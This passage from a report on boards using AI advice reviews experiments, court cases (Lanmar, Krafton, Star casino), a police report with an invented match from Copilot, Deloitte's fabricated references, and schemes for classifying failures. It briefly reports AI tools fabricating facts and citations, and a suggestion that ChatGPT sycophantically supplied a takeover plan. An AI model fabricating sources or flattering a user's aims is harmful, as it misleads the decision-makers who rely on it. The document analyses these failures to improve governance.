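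The AI board did better than the human boards on almost everything. It cited figures from the papers, resolved discrepancies between them and turned its choices into concrete actions. The assessors found that the human boards made little use of the papers and talked around the options. According to INSEAD's summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the AI board was weaker on trust-building and empathy. The researchers conclude that AI boards won't replace human ones but can already be used to rehearse a discussion, test options and reveal blind spots.

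This seriously challenges the idea that human discussion is the safe alternative, especially on preparation. A board whose members haven't read the papers won't catch an omission in the summary either. But the experiment had only one AI board and one business case, and the assessors rated the discussion, not the results of the decision. A clear resolution counted in the AI board's favour, but agents that share a model may reach one easily because they have little to disagree about.

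A larger experiment tested AI in a more modest role, helping people use what they already know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each person had some information the others lacked, and each person's share pointed to a different candidate, so they could find the right one only by pooling what they knew. Groups are often bad at this because they spend their time on what everyone already knows. A board can likewise overlook what only one director knows from reading the full board paper.

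In some groups, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus. It had no information about which candidate was right. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of those without. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member separately. However, members shared significantly more of their private information about the right candidate only when it wrote to the whole group.

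Success required a unanimous vote, and facilitated groups were also much more likely to agree, so some of the gain may come from agreement alone. The study did not compare the AI with a human facilitator, and a good chair already does much of this work. Still, it is encouraging that the AI helped without recommending anyone, because the group had no AI recommendation to over-rely on. Its errors could still have disrupted the discussion.

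### How caveats disappear before the vote

Important assumptions, uncertainties, conditions or dissent can be lost or weakened as information passes through the stages of a board's decision, even when nobody relies on AI too much. Hill (2026) calls this qualification attrition in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*.

Suppose an AI tool predicts, with moderate confidence, that closing a depot will save £2 million a year if parcel volumes stay above 40,000 a week and a nearby site renews its lease. The manager's paper states that "analysis shows a saving of £2 million a year". The minutes record that the board noted the saving and approved the closure. Each version reasonably shortens the one before, but the two conditions and the moderate confidence have been lost.

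If each of four steps keeps a particular caveat 80% of the time, the caveat survives all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Hill points out that a very short summary can still keep the vital conditions, while a long report can obscure them.

Hill calls the result a formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds a sound decision needs and the grounds that the people approving it can find, understand and challenge. Hill argues that this gap makes a bad decision more likely even if the analysis was good and everyone relied on the AI to the right degree. In the depot example, the tool was right, the manager was right to trust it and the directors were right to trust the manager. Another approval would not help if the new approver saw the same shortened paper.

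Nobody has tested this theory yet. Hill acknowledges that the process is older than AI, but suggests that AI could intensify it by producing more intermediate versions, faster, each of which looks complete. Peters and Chin-Yee found that AI summaries often drop the limits of a finding, which is some evidence for the first step, but there is none for the whole route from the tool's answer to the board minutes. Hill proposes comparing successive drafts of real recommendations and asking the people who approved them to name the main conditions. A company secretary could try this with last quarter's papers.

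The loss may also continue after the vote. Some AI systems draw on a board's past decisions, as SKAI does in Kazakhstan. If the depot minute is among the records, a later paper could cite the £2 million saving as something the board had already established.

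## What has happened when decision-makers acted on faulty AI advice?

Experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice, but not how much doing so harms an organisation. Court cases are better evidence of that harm, because litigation brings out messages and documents that would normally stay private. Two judgments from 2026 each trace a business decision to a conversation with ChatGPT. In two further cases, from 2025, the error reached the decision-makers in a paper from an organisation they trusted.

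### Lanmar: a part-owner treated as an employee

Lanmar is an Australian defence consulting firm with about 40 employees. Its three directors, Drew Landes, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, each controlled a third of its shares. In early 2025, while the firm was preparing a bid for a large naval contract, Drebber and O'Connor became unhappy with Landes' contribution. One of them called him "a complete dud" in a text message. They then asked ChatGPT how to deal with him.

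Cole and Cooper's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* describes the document the AI produced, titled "HR problem resolution". It applied a step-by-step framework for managing staff. Some of the steps, such as diverting business from Lanmar to companies that did not include Landes, could have breached the two directors' own duties. The last step was to take away Landes's management role, leaving him little more than a passive shareholder.

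The basic error was treating the dispute as an employment law matter, when Landes was a director and part-owner. Australian courts can intervene when those who control a company treat a shareholder unfairly, which the law calls oppression. Shutting an owner out of management may be oppressive if nobody makes a reasonable offer for the owner's shares. So the two directors needed to consider a fair offer, which an employee's performance plan would not include. Cole and Cooper think reasonable offers might have won the directors the case.

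The published accounts don't quote the prompts, so it is hard to say whether the error began in the question or the answer. If the two men asked about an underperforming colleague, ChatGPT may have had no information about who owned the company. They didn't consult a lawyer, who would have asked about ownership.

According to The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*, Landes spotted the error himself and replied to the plan in writing that he was a director, not staff. Drebber and O'Connor carried on, and over the following months they hired people without him, told the firm's bankers not to speak to him, kept him out of the naval bid and outvoted him on dividends and bonuses. The judge suspected that O'Connor had used ChatGPT to draft one of the resolutions, because its generic wording included "he or she" although all the directors were men.

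In July 2026 the New South Wales Supreme Court found that Drebber and O'Connor had oppressed Landes' company as a shareholder. It appointed a receiver to sell all the shares in Lanmar together, including their own. They had tried to remove only Landes, and had earlier refused his proposal that they buy him out for A$8.1 million. The court rejected both sides' valuations of the firm, so nobody can say how much they lost by refusing.

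The two directors already wanted Landes gone before they consulted ChatGPT, and Lawyerly reports that they relied on its advice "in part". The judge also accepted that they probably believed he was underperforming. A good adviser could have agreed with them and still warned them that their plan was likely to end in court.

### Krafton: a correct warning, then a takeover plan

Krafton, a South Korean video game company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It also agreed to an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's later revenue. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) explains in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* that Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, reaching the full $250 million at about $150 million in revenue. The contract also left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill,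 in operational control, and allowed Krafton to fire them only for serious misconduct.

In May 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing the game *Subnautica 2* in August would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million. In its own analysis, Krafton valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. Changhan Kim, the chief executive who had led the purchase, was afraid of looking like a "pushover" and began to consider firing the three executives.

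Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim on 2 June that if the company dismissed them for cause, it would probably still owe the earnout and might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also replied that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He later deleted this chat, so the only record of the answer is his message complaining to Park about it. He wrote that ChatGPT "starts to answer" this way, which may mean that its earlier replies had been more encouraging.

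*How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* attributes the human warning to Krafton's legal team, but the judgment shows that it came from Park. The correction matters a little because Kim got the warning from the executive who knew the studio best. Park had also told him that the game was not in such bad shape, so a claim that it wasn't ready could be challenged in court.

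Kim kept pursuing the idea. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he formed a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or else take over the studio. When he asked how to proceed if there was no deal, ChatGPT produced a strategy that included locking down the studio's publishing rights, presenting the dispute to fans as a matter of quality, preparing material for a legal defence and offering key staff money to stay.

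Krafton followed most of this over the next month. It locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the online store where millions of people had registered interest in the game. It posted a message on the studio's websites falsely saying that the founders were considering an invitation to return to lead the project. On 1 July it fired Gill and both founders, giving as its only reason that they intended to release the game too early.

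ChatGPT's answer about the earnout was sound, and it agreed with Park's. Krafton went wrong mainly when Kim stopped asking whether he could avoid the payment and asked how to proceed without a deal. The resulting plan depended on the unstated assumption that Krafton was entitled to take control of the studio, but the contract gave that control to the people Krafton was about to fire.

*Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026) quotes a law firm's suggestion that the episode may illustrate sycophancy. Sycophancy could explain the takeover plan, but it doesn't fit ChatGPT's first answer well, because Kim plainly did not want to hear that the earnout was difficult to cancel. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT answered a different question each time, and Kim acted on the answer he liked.

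Several people at Krafton could see the problem. Its creative director thought the studio should go ahead with an early release that year, and a manager who worked with the studio told a colleague that people seemed to be making excuses to avoid paying. But none of them could overrule the chief executive, and a check on AI advice is not much use if the person who wants the advice can ignore the check.

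In March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Krafton had breached the contract. It reinstated Gill with full authority over the studio, including over when to release the game, and gave the studio more time to earn the payout. Dhanawade and colleagues put the extension at 258 days, the length of Gill's absence. The court left any damages to a second phase of the case. Its judgment quotes the chatbot's plan at length as evidence of what Krafton was trying to do.

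### West Midlands Police: a football match that never happened

In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group had to advise on whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. Such groups include the council, the police and other services, and rely heavily on the police for intelligence about visiting fans. West Midlands Police gave the group a report that supported keeping the Maccabi fans out, and the group advised doing so.

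The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, at first told MPs that the force did not use AI and blamed an internet search. In January 2026 he told them that the false match had in fact come from Microsoft Copilot.

A chatbot introduced the fabrication during police research, well before the advisory group met. An officer or any member of the group could have caught it by looking up West Ham's past fixtures. But the group received the information as police intelligence, with no sign that the chatbot had supplied part of it.

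Maccabi's supporters did not attend the match in November. In January, Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, criticised the force for confirmation bias, or looking for evidence to support a position it already favoured. He also found it had exaggerated the trouble at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

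The match Copilot invented was one of several inaccuracies, and the force might well have recommended the ban without it, so it would be wrong to say that Copilot caused the ban. Confirmation bias may also explain why the error went uncorrected, because people rarely double-check a detail that supports what they already think.

### Deloitte: invented references in a consultant's report

The Australian government's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department needed to know whether the system followed the law and its own policy. It published Deloitte's report in July 2025.

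Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte replaced it with a corrected version, in which the firm disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte also agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

Deloitte's reviewers could have caught the errors before delivery, and the department's officials before publication. Both missed them, and an outsider who knew the field well found them by recognising that a colleague had never written one of the cited works. A busy board member without that knowledge would probably have seen only a long, respectable-looking list of references.

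The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. If so, the errors were not material in the strict sense. But Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations that rested on an undisclosed and faulty method. He has a point, at least about the quotation, because a review of whether a system is lawful depends on what the courts have said, and the department had paid for that research so that it would not have to repeat it.

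### The Star casino case

The best-known judicial comments on AI in the boardroom come from a case in which AI did no harm. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, sued former directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino operator, over their handling of money-laundering risks. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) reports that in March the court found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties, and dismissed the case against seven non-executive directors.

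*ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June the court ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000, and disqualified them for six and seven years respectively. ASIC will not appeal against the dismissal of its case against the other directors, according to *Former Star Entertainment CEO Matt Bekier hit with six-year ban* (Business News Australia).

AI came up because the board papers were so long. The directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to absorb hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some critical papers arrived only minutes beforehand. Justice Lee criticized this argument because a board can and must control the information it receives (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026, *The role of AI in corporate governance*).

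The non-executives succeeded for a different reason. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that they were entitled to rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to bring serious risks to their attention, and neither did. Some of the relevant facts were in the board packs, but in appendices or in reports that understated them.

Justice Lee then discussed how AI might help with overloaded packs. He accepted that many directors already use it informally to prepare for meetings, and he saw considerable potential in it. But he warned against "private reliance" on computer-generated summaries, "unregulated by any agreed policy" (quoted in Lumsden, *AI governance*, 2026). According to Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026), he did not regard such summaries as a substitute for careful reading. Directors should get papers they can digest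 without AI.

*AI and board reporting*, published by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, also reports his theory that packs grow because they unofficially protect the people who prepare them from criticism, as well as officially informing the board. AI could easily make packs even longer, because managers who expect directors to summarise the papers with a chatbot have less reason to keep them short.

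### How much weight do the judge's remarks carry?

Lawyers call such remarks obiter dicta, meaning a judge's comments that were not needed to decide the case. Later courts may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them. Fasken's *AI in the boardroom* (2026) notes that AI was not central to the finding against the two executives. Nobody had asked the court to decide whether a director who reads only a chatbot's summary has breached a duty.

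According to Sharry and colleagues, no Australian court had previously considered how boards use AI, so lawyers will cite the case. In a lecture, Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, also endorsed Justice Lee's call for controlled and transparent use. The endorsement is a good indication of how senior judges are thinking, but a lecture doesn't bind anyone either. Maddocks says there are no specific legal rules yet, but predicts significant legal risk for a director who relies solely on AI to summarise the board papers.

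The non-executives were cleared because they had relied on two senior officers whose job was to raise the alarm. That reason may matter more in a future case than the remarks about AI. If a director instead missed a clear warning in the main papers because a private chatbot summary left it out, the director could not say that management had hidden the risk, and the chatbot would have had no duty to report it. No court has ruled on such facts, but that director looks much more exposed to liability than the non-executives who were cleared.

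### Can directors rely on AI under Australian law?

Australian directors must act with reasonable care, and the law gives them some protection when they rely on other people. Bell examines whether this protection extends to AI. It was written for human advisers and applies poorly to software.

Directors may delegate their powers to a committee, an employee or any other person, but not to software, because it is not a person in law. They can delegate to a manager who uses AI, but they stay responsible for what the manager does unless they had reasonable grounds to believe that the manager was reliable and competent. Bell leaves open whether this means competent at the task, at using AI, or both. He also says that a lawful delegation may become unlawful if the manager simply passes the task to a chatbot.

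A separate rule, section 189 of the Corporations Act, covers directors who rely on information or advice but make the decision themselves. If its conditions are met, a court presumes that the reliance was reasonable. One condition is that the director independently assessed the advice, which is difficult if the director cannot find out what data the AI system used or how it reached its answer.

Australia also has a business judgment rule, which protects directors who make an honest and informed decision that turns out badly. They must have no material personal interest in the matter and must rationally believe the decision is in the company's best interests. Bell considers it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopts a chatbot's recommendation could use this defence. The rule protects a director's own judgement, and such a director has arguably not exercised any.

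A director who loses one of these protections has to defend the decision without a helpful presumption, but the loss does not prove that the director broke the law. A director who used a chatbot to find questions, but also read the papers and then debated the decision with colleagues, should have little to fear from any of these rules.

Some scholars worry about the opposite mistake, failing to use AI. Bell discusses arguments that directors may one day have to use AI to count as properly informed, particularly when a decision involves very large amounts of data. He thinks requiring boards to consult every source that AI could search may go too far, and that the core question is whether the board has enough reliable information to decide. That seems to me the right reading of present law, though the answer could change as directors' use of AI becomes normal.

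### How Delaware compares

More than half of large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its corporation law applies to many of the directors in the surveys of AI use. Section 141(e) of that law protects directors who rely in good faith on certain people and records.

| | Australia, section 189 | Delaware, section 141(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom directors may rely on | Employees, professional advisers and experts, other directors and officers, board committees | Officers, employees, board committees, and other people with relevant expertise; also company records |
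| Main conditions | Good faith, an independent assessment and, for employees and advisers, a reasonable belief in their competence | Good faith and, for outside experts, a reasonable belief in their competence and reasonable care in choosing them |
| Effect | The court presumes the reliance was reasonable unless someone proves otherwise | Full protection for the director |

Delaware's wording is more generous, because it does not expressly require an independent assessment. But it refers to advice from a "person", so a director who relied directly on ChatGPT would have trouble claiming the protection for expert advice. The protection would be much easier to claim for a report from a consulting firm that had used ChatGPT, provided the company chose the firm carefully and the directors had no reason to suspect a problem.

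In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. It held that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that the directors should have asked how the chief executive had arrived at the price. A court might make the same criticism of a board that accepted a chatbot's valuation without asking about its assumptions.

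Delaware directors face less financial risk than this suggests. After that case, the state allowed companies to adopt charter provisions that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies have done so. The Krafton judgment doesn't settle the question of reliance, because it concerned a broken contract and not the duties of Krafton's directors.

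### The failures that nobody sees

These cases came to light because somebody had a reason to object and a way to prove the fault. Landes owned a third of Lanmar and could sue. The studio's former owners stood to lose up to $250 million, and although Kim had deleted the AI chat, his messages to Park survived. MPs questioned the police about a controversial ban. Rudge could read Deloitte's report because the government had published it.

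When a company makes a poor acquisition after reading a faulty AI forecast, nobody may have both a reason and an opportunity to expose the error. The sellers are happy with the price, the directors don't want to publicize the mistake, and the shareholders never see the board paper. The board itself may blame the market. Errors that directors catch before the vote also leave no public trace, and neither does good advice that prevents a bad deal. We therefore can't tell from the known cases how often AI advice causes harm, or whether boards that use it make better or worse decisions overall.

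These cases also give a distorted picture of which errors matter. An outsider can discover that a football match never took place or that a book doesn't exist, but would need both the summary and the confidential board pack to discover that the summary left out a condition on page 140. None of the four cases in which AI advice went wrong involved such an omission, although tests on medical and legal documents suggest that omission is now more common than fabrication. The lack of such cases is therefore only weak evidence that boards are avoiding the problem.

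## How can the failures be classified?

A board that puts Lanmar and Krafton in one category, because both appear to have followed bad advice from ChatGPT, will miss that they needed different remedies. The two Lanmar directors needed a lawyer. Krafton's chief executive had already heard the right warning from a colleague, so the company needed someone who could stop him.

A useful classification has categories that lead to different remedies. It should also cover the failures known so far, including omissions, which rarely reach the news. Two people who classify the same failure separately should usually choose the same category. Otherwise, the pattern of failures in the board's log may change only because a different person is keeping it.

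### Schemes that sort by type of risk or by cause

Most existing classification schemes cover all kinds of AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) distinguishes schemes that sort incidents by why they happened from those that sort them by the harm they caused. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, hosts both kinds, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

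NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards agency, covers 12 types of risk. Five of them bear on the quality of advice to a board:

- confabulation, meaning false content that a system presents confidently
- harmful bias or homogenisation, which includes output that is too uniform
- human-AI configuration, which includes both over-reliance and needless distrust
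- information integrity, which includes content that mixes fact with opinion or hides uncertainty
- value chain and component integration, such as data or software from a supplier that nobody vetted

The other seven are weapons information, dangerous or hateful content, data privacy, environmental impacts, information security, intellectual property, and obscene or abusive content. NIST drew on a public working group and public comments, and included only risks for which it found evidence. It named some risks after their outcome and others after their source, so the categories overlap. For example, if a director believes a figure that the AI invented, the failure is both confabulation and human-AI configuration.

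*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at MIT, collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them in two ways. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system came into use. Its domain taxonomy has seven areas: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious use; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

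For each taxonomy, the researchers tested an existing scheme on a sample of risks and revised it until the risks fitted. They attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. These are shares of the risks people have written about, so they don't measure how often either causes an actual failure.

### Schemes that sort by people and organisations

Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed research from fields including journalism, healthcare and defence. They follow the use of AI through four stages (dividing up the work, interaction, feedback and long-term adoption) and group the risks into six clusters:

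- trust miscalibration, or relying on a system too much or too little
- cognitive burden, when checking the output takes more effort than people can spare
- accountability gaps, when nobody is sure who is responsible
- capability erosion, as people lose skills they no longer practise
- goal misalignment, when the system pursues something other than what its users value
- AI anxiety and technostress

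Failures in one cluster can cause failures in another. Directors overloaded by a 400-page board pack may turn to AI summaries. After a few years they may be worse at reading accounts unaided, which makes them depend on the summaries even more. A longer explanation from the AI system is a sensible remedy, but it gives tired readers more to check and may push them into accepting the system's answer. These chains are plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the links between clusters are largely untested.

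The UK's Government Communications service took a more practical approach in *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), developed while it was introducing Assist, an AI tool now used in more than 200 government organisations. The toolkit has six categories of risk: quality assurance; task-tool mismatch; perceptions, emotions and signalling; workflow and organisational challenges; ethics; and human connection and technological over-reliance. The team examined a random sample of early prompts, asked how each use could go wrong, and refined the categories using advice from outside experts and existing lists of risks, including MIT's. For Assist, they identified over 100 possible risks and prioritised 33.

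The table compares the four schemes by classifying the same error under each. It uses the earlier example of a finance paper whose summary omits a condition, the sale of a warehouse.

| Scheme | Where the missing condition would go |
|---|---|
| NIST | Perhaps information integrity, though no category clearly covers omissions |
| Slattery and colleagues | Cause: AI, unintentional, after deployment. Domain: misinformation, human-computer interaction or system limitations |
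| Ahmed and colleagues | No category for the omission itself; a director's failure to notice it could be trust miscalibration or cognitive burden |
| Government Communications | Quality assurance, together with invented references and wrong figures |

The MIT causal labels would be the same for the football match that Copilot invented, so they barely distinguish between the failures that matter to a board. The UK toolkit comes closest to a remedy, because it covers whether users have the knowledge and time to check the output. But it is mainly for organisations introducing a tool to their staff, and is much less useful to directors who receive a finished paper without knowing that AI helped to write it.

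### Do two people choose the same category?

None of these four schemes comes with a test of whether users classify the same case alike. Slattery and colleagues had a single reviewer classify each risk, so there was nobody to disagree. Researchers have run such tests on other classifications of AI incidents, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

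Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a company secretary and a director separately sort 20 failures into five categories and agree on 15, or 75%. If each puts 60% of the failures in the same category and 10% in each of the other four, they would agree 40% of the time by chance (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²). Kappa is then 0.58. By common convention, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial agreement and anything higher is almost perfect.

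Engineers can largely agree on how to classify technical faults. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 incidents into four root causes, with a kappa of 0.89 on the 31 classified twice. Before the classification began, two people had tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and rewritten it where they disagreed. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 for 150 incidents, after the classifiers had reconciled their differences. That study included only incidents with a documented root cause, which a board investigating a poor acquisition won't usually have.

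Perfect agreement can also overstate how reliable a classification is. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and one outside engineer chose the same category for all 20 incidents in a test. Two people who normally agree on 90% of incidents would agree on all 20 about one time in eight. Some of the incidents also fitted two categories. For example, invented legal citations could count as hallucination (the mechanism) or legal liability (the consequence). Both people chose legal liability, but a third might have chosen hallucination.

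People seem to find it harder to agree on the causes of AI failures than on the harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 AI incidents involving children, and a second person classified 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. Good overall agreement can also hide poor agreement on a single category. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations respond to AI incidents, two people reached substantial agreement overall but very little on protections against conflicts of interest (a kappa of 0.17).

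The information available to the classifiers also affects how well they agree. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports higher agreement on which conversations contained an invisible failure when the classification used a set of signals about each conversation (kappa 0.83) than when it used the transcript alone (kappa 0.46). A board would probably classify failures better if it first collected the prompt, the output, the drafts and the minutes.

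### Two questions for a board

The classification below combines these schemes with the failures described so far, and nobody has tested it. It sorts failures by where the fault entered the advice path and what would have revealed it before the vote.

To find where the fault entered, someone compares what went into each step with what came out, and stops at the first step that made the advice misleading:

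- Source material: the fault was there before anyone used the AI system.
- System: the material and the question were sound, but the output was not.
- Question: the prompt contained a bad premise or lacked a fact the system needed.
- Handling by staff: the output was sound, but the board paper was not.
- Reading by the board: the paper was sound, but the directors misunderstood it or gave it the wrong weight.

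The answer to the second question is the easiest check that would have revealed the fault. Checking a source means comparing the advice with a document. Repeating the query includes rewording it or reversing its premise. An outsider is a person who knows the subject and had no part in the paper. A second AI system doesn't count as an outsider, because it may make the same mistake. If none of these checks would have worked, only the outcome could reveal the fault.

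| Where the fault entered | Board example | What would reveal it | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source material | The surveys behind a safety plan left out contractors | Asking an outsider, such as a contractor's site manager | Survey everyone on site |
| Source material | A sales model trained on price rises of 2% or 3% forecasts the effect of a 20% rise | Only the outcome | Try the new price in one region first |
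| System | A section on competitors cites a market report that doesn't exist | Checking a source | Have staff open every important reference |
| System | A summary omits the warehouse sale on which a loan forecast depends | Checking a source, here the full paper | Have at least one director read the original |
| System | The tool misreads a revenue column on some attempts but not others | Repeating the query | Run important calculations several times |
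| Question | "How do we close this site?" produces a plan that never considers keeping it | Repeating the query with the opposite premise | Ask for all the main options, including no change |
| Handling by staff | A manager cuts the condition that parcel volumes must stay above 40,000 a week | Checking a source, here the tool's original answer | Attach the answer to the paper |
| Reading by the board | Directors treat an AI review as independent support, although it used only their own notes | Asking an outsider | Get a view from someone who hasn't seen the board's conclusion |

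Three of these faults entered through the system but require different changes, so the table needs the second question. For the price rise, an outsider could point out that the model has no data on increases of that size. This would show that the forecast is untested, but only customers' reactions can show whether it is wrong.

### Classifying the known cases

The cases from the courts, the police and Deloitte fit the scheme as follows:

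- Lanmar: probably the question, if the directors didn't tell ChatGPT that Landes was a part-owner. Asking an outsider, such as a lawyer, would have revealed the fault.
- Krafton: the question, which took for granted that the company could seize control of the studio. Checking a source, the purchase contract, would have revealed it.
- West Midlands Police: the system, which invented a match. Checking a source, West Ham's past fixtures, would have revealed it.
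- Deloitte: probably the system, which appears to have invented references. Checking a source, such as a library catalogue, would have revealed them.
- Star: handling by staff, with no AI fault, because management's papers understated serious risks. Checking a source, the appendices, would have revealed some of them.

The word "probably" is worth keeping in a board's records. Sidhu and colleagues describe an older scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, in which every label is also marked "known" or "potential". Without the prompts, Lanmar's label would be marked "potential".

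### When one event contains several faults

The police case had at least three faults. Copilot invented the match, officers didn't check a detail that suited the view they already held, and nothing in the report showed that the match came from a chatbot. Under the rule of stopping at the first fault, this case would count only as a "system" failure, which is the part the force could do least about. A board should therefore record every fault in an event, and count events and faults separately so that three faults in one event aren't mistaken for three events.

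The Krafton case is hard to classify using the second question. The contract would have revealed the fault, so the error wasn't silent, but the chief executive had already dismissed two warnings, and another check would have added little. Cases like this need an extra note, "revealed but ignored", to direct attention to who had the power to stop the decision.

It can also be unclear whether the fault lies in the question or the system. A director might ask for "last year's margin" without naming a division, and the tool might guess which one. The question was vague, but a good adviser would have asked which division the director meant, so two people could reasonably classify the failure differently. The simplest rule is to record both faults, since the director can ask more precisely and the company can look for a tool that asks for clarification when a request is vague.

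To find more of these boundary cases, a board could have two people separately classify the same past errors, then write a rule for each disagreement, as the engineers did with their rulebook. Few boards know of 20 failures, so most would need to include mistakes caught before the vote. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect such near misses, but no widely used system does so for AI.

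### What "hallucination" and "human error" can hide

"Hallucination" describes the output and suggests that the only remedy is a better model. Some commenters on NIST's draft also objected that the word attributes human characteristics to software. A more practical objection is that similar fabrications can have different causes. The prompt may have lacked a detail, the tool may have had no access to the right documents, or the model may tend to guess when it should decline to answer. An organisation can fix the first two itself and address the third by choosing another model. Whatever the cause, it can also have someone look up the references.

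The label "human error" is just as vague. Government Communications argues that people can oversee AI properly only if they have relevant expertise, enough time and the authority to object. Lanmar's two directors lacked the expertise. The Star directors complained that they lacked the time. Krafton's staff could see the problem but had no authority over the chief executive. Training is the usual response to human error, but it would have helped only at Lanmar.

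Blaming the chatbot can also hide a human decision. According to a picture caption in Gioino's *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million bonus* (2026), "ChatGPT told the company to oust" the studio's chief executive. ChatGPT wrote the takeover plan, but Kim had asked for it. A board that believed the caption might ban ChatGPT and leave its own chief executive free to ignore the next warning.

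The wording of an incident report can affect how the failure is classified. Slattery and colleagues followed the wording of their sources, so when a source described what "the model generates", they sometimes attributed the risk to AI even though the writer probably held the developers responsible. A company secretary could describe the same failure as "the chatbot left out the warehouse sale" or "we asked for a summary without telling the chatbot what the board was voting on". Both can be true, but the second gives the board something to change before its next meeting.

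## Which decisions would suffer most from an undetected failure?

Checking an AI-assisted paper properly takes time, because somebody has to open the sources, repeat the calculation or read the long document that the summary replaced. A board that sees a hundred papers a year can do this for only a few, so it needs to know its critical decision points, which are the decisions, including decisions not to act, where an undetected failure would cause large or lasting harm.

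Many boards have started something similar. In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, cited by Birchall, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should keep as AI improves. That review is sensible, but leaving a decision to people doesn't protect it from bad advice. People made the final decisions at Lanmar, Krafton and Birmingham's safety advisory group.

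A board secretary could find the critical decision points in five steps:

1. List everything the board decides or receives in a year.
2. Mark where AI enters each advice path.
3. Judge what harm an undetected error could do.
4. Put rough numbers on the main candidates, and see whether the order survives different guesses.
5. Add any item that could cause deaths or ruin the organisation, whatever its number.

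### Decisions and reports for noting

Much of the list already exists. Many boards keep a schedule of reserved matters, which sets out what only the full board may decide. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Matters reserved for the board* explains that the UK Corporate Governance Code calls for a formal schedule. The secretary can add decisions from the committees' terms of reference and from regular items on the yearly agenda, such as the budget.

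Reports that the board only notes are the easiest items to miss, because a list of votes would leave them out. The National Audit Office's *Schedule of matters reserved* (2024) includes receiving committee reports as well as decisions such as appointing or removing the board secretary. The *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2025) of Mitie, a British services company, provides for the board to receive reports on any matter it considers significant.

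When a board notes a report, it is often deciding to change nothing. If a safety report shows incidents falling, the board will probably leave staffing and training as they are, and nobody will think of this as a decision.

The law may also give directors less protection here. *Information, oversight and modern duty of care*, a commentary by the law firm Corrs on the Star casino case, points out that Australia's business judgment rule covers conscious decisions but not the supervision of risk. The directors had continued Star's relationship with Suncity, a company that brought gamblers to the casino. Justice Lee refused to treat this as a business judgment, partly because the minutes recorded no such decision. If a board considers a report and concludes that nothing needs to change, the minutes should record that conclusion and the reason.

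### Where AI enters

For each item, the secretary asks the paper's author whether an AI system summarised, drafted, forecast or checked any of it. Consultants should answer the same question about their reports. The secretary also records whether directors are likely to use their own chatbots on the paper, and whether the same tool was used for several items, because one mistake could then affect all of them.

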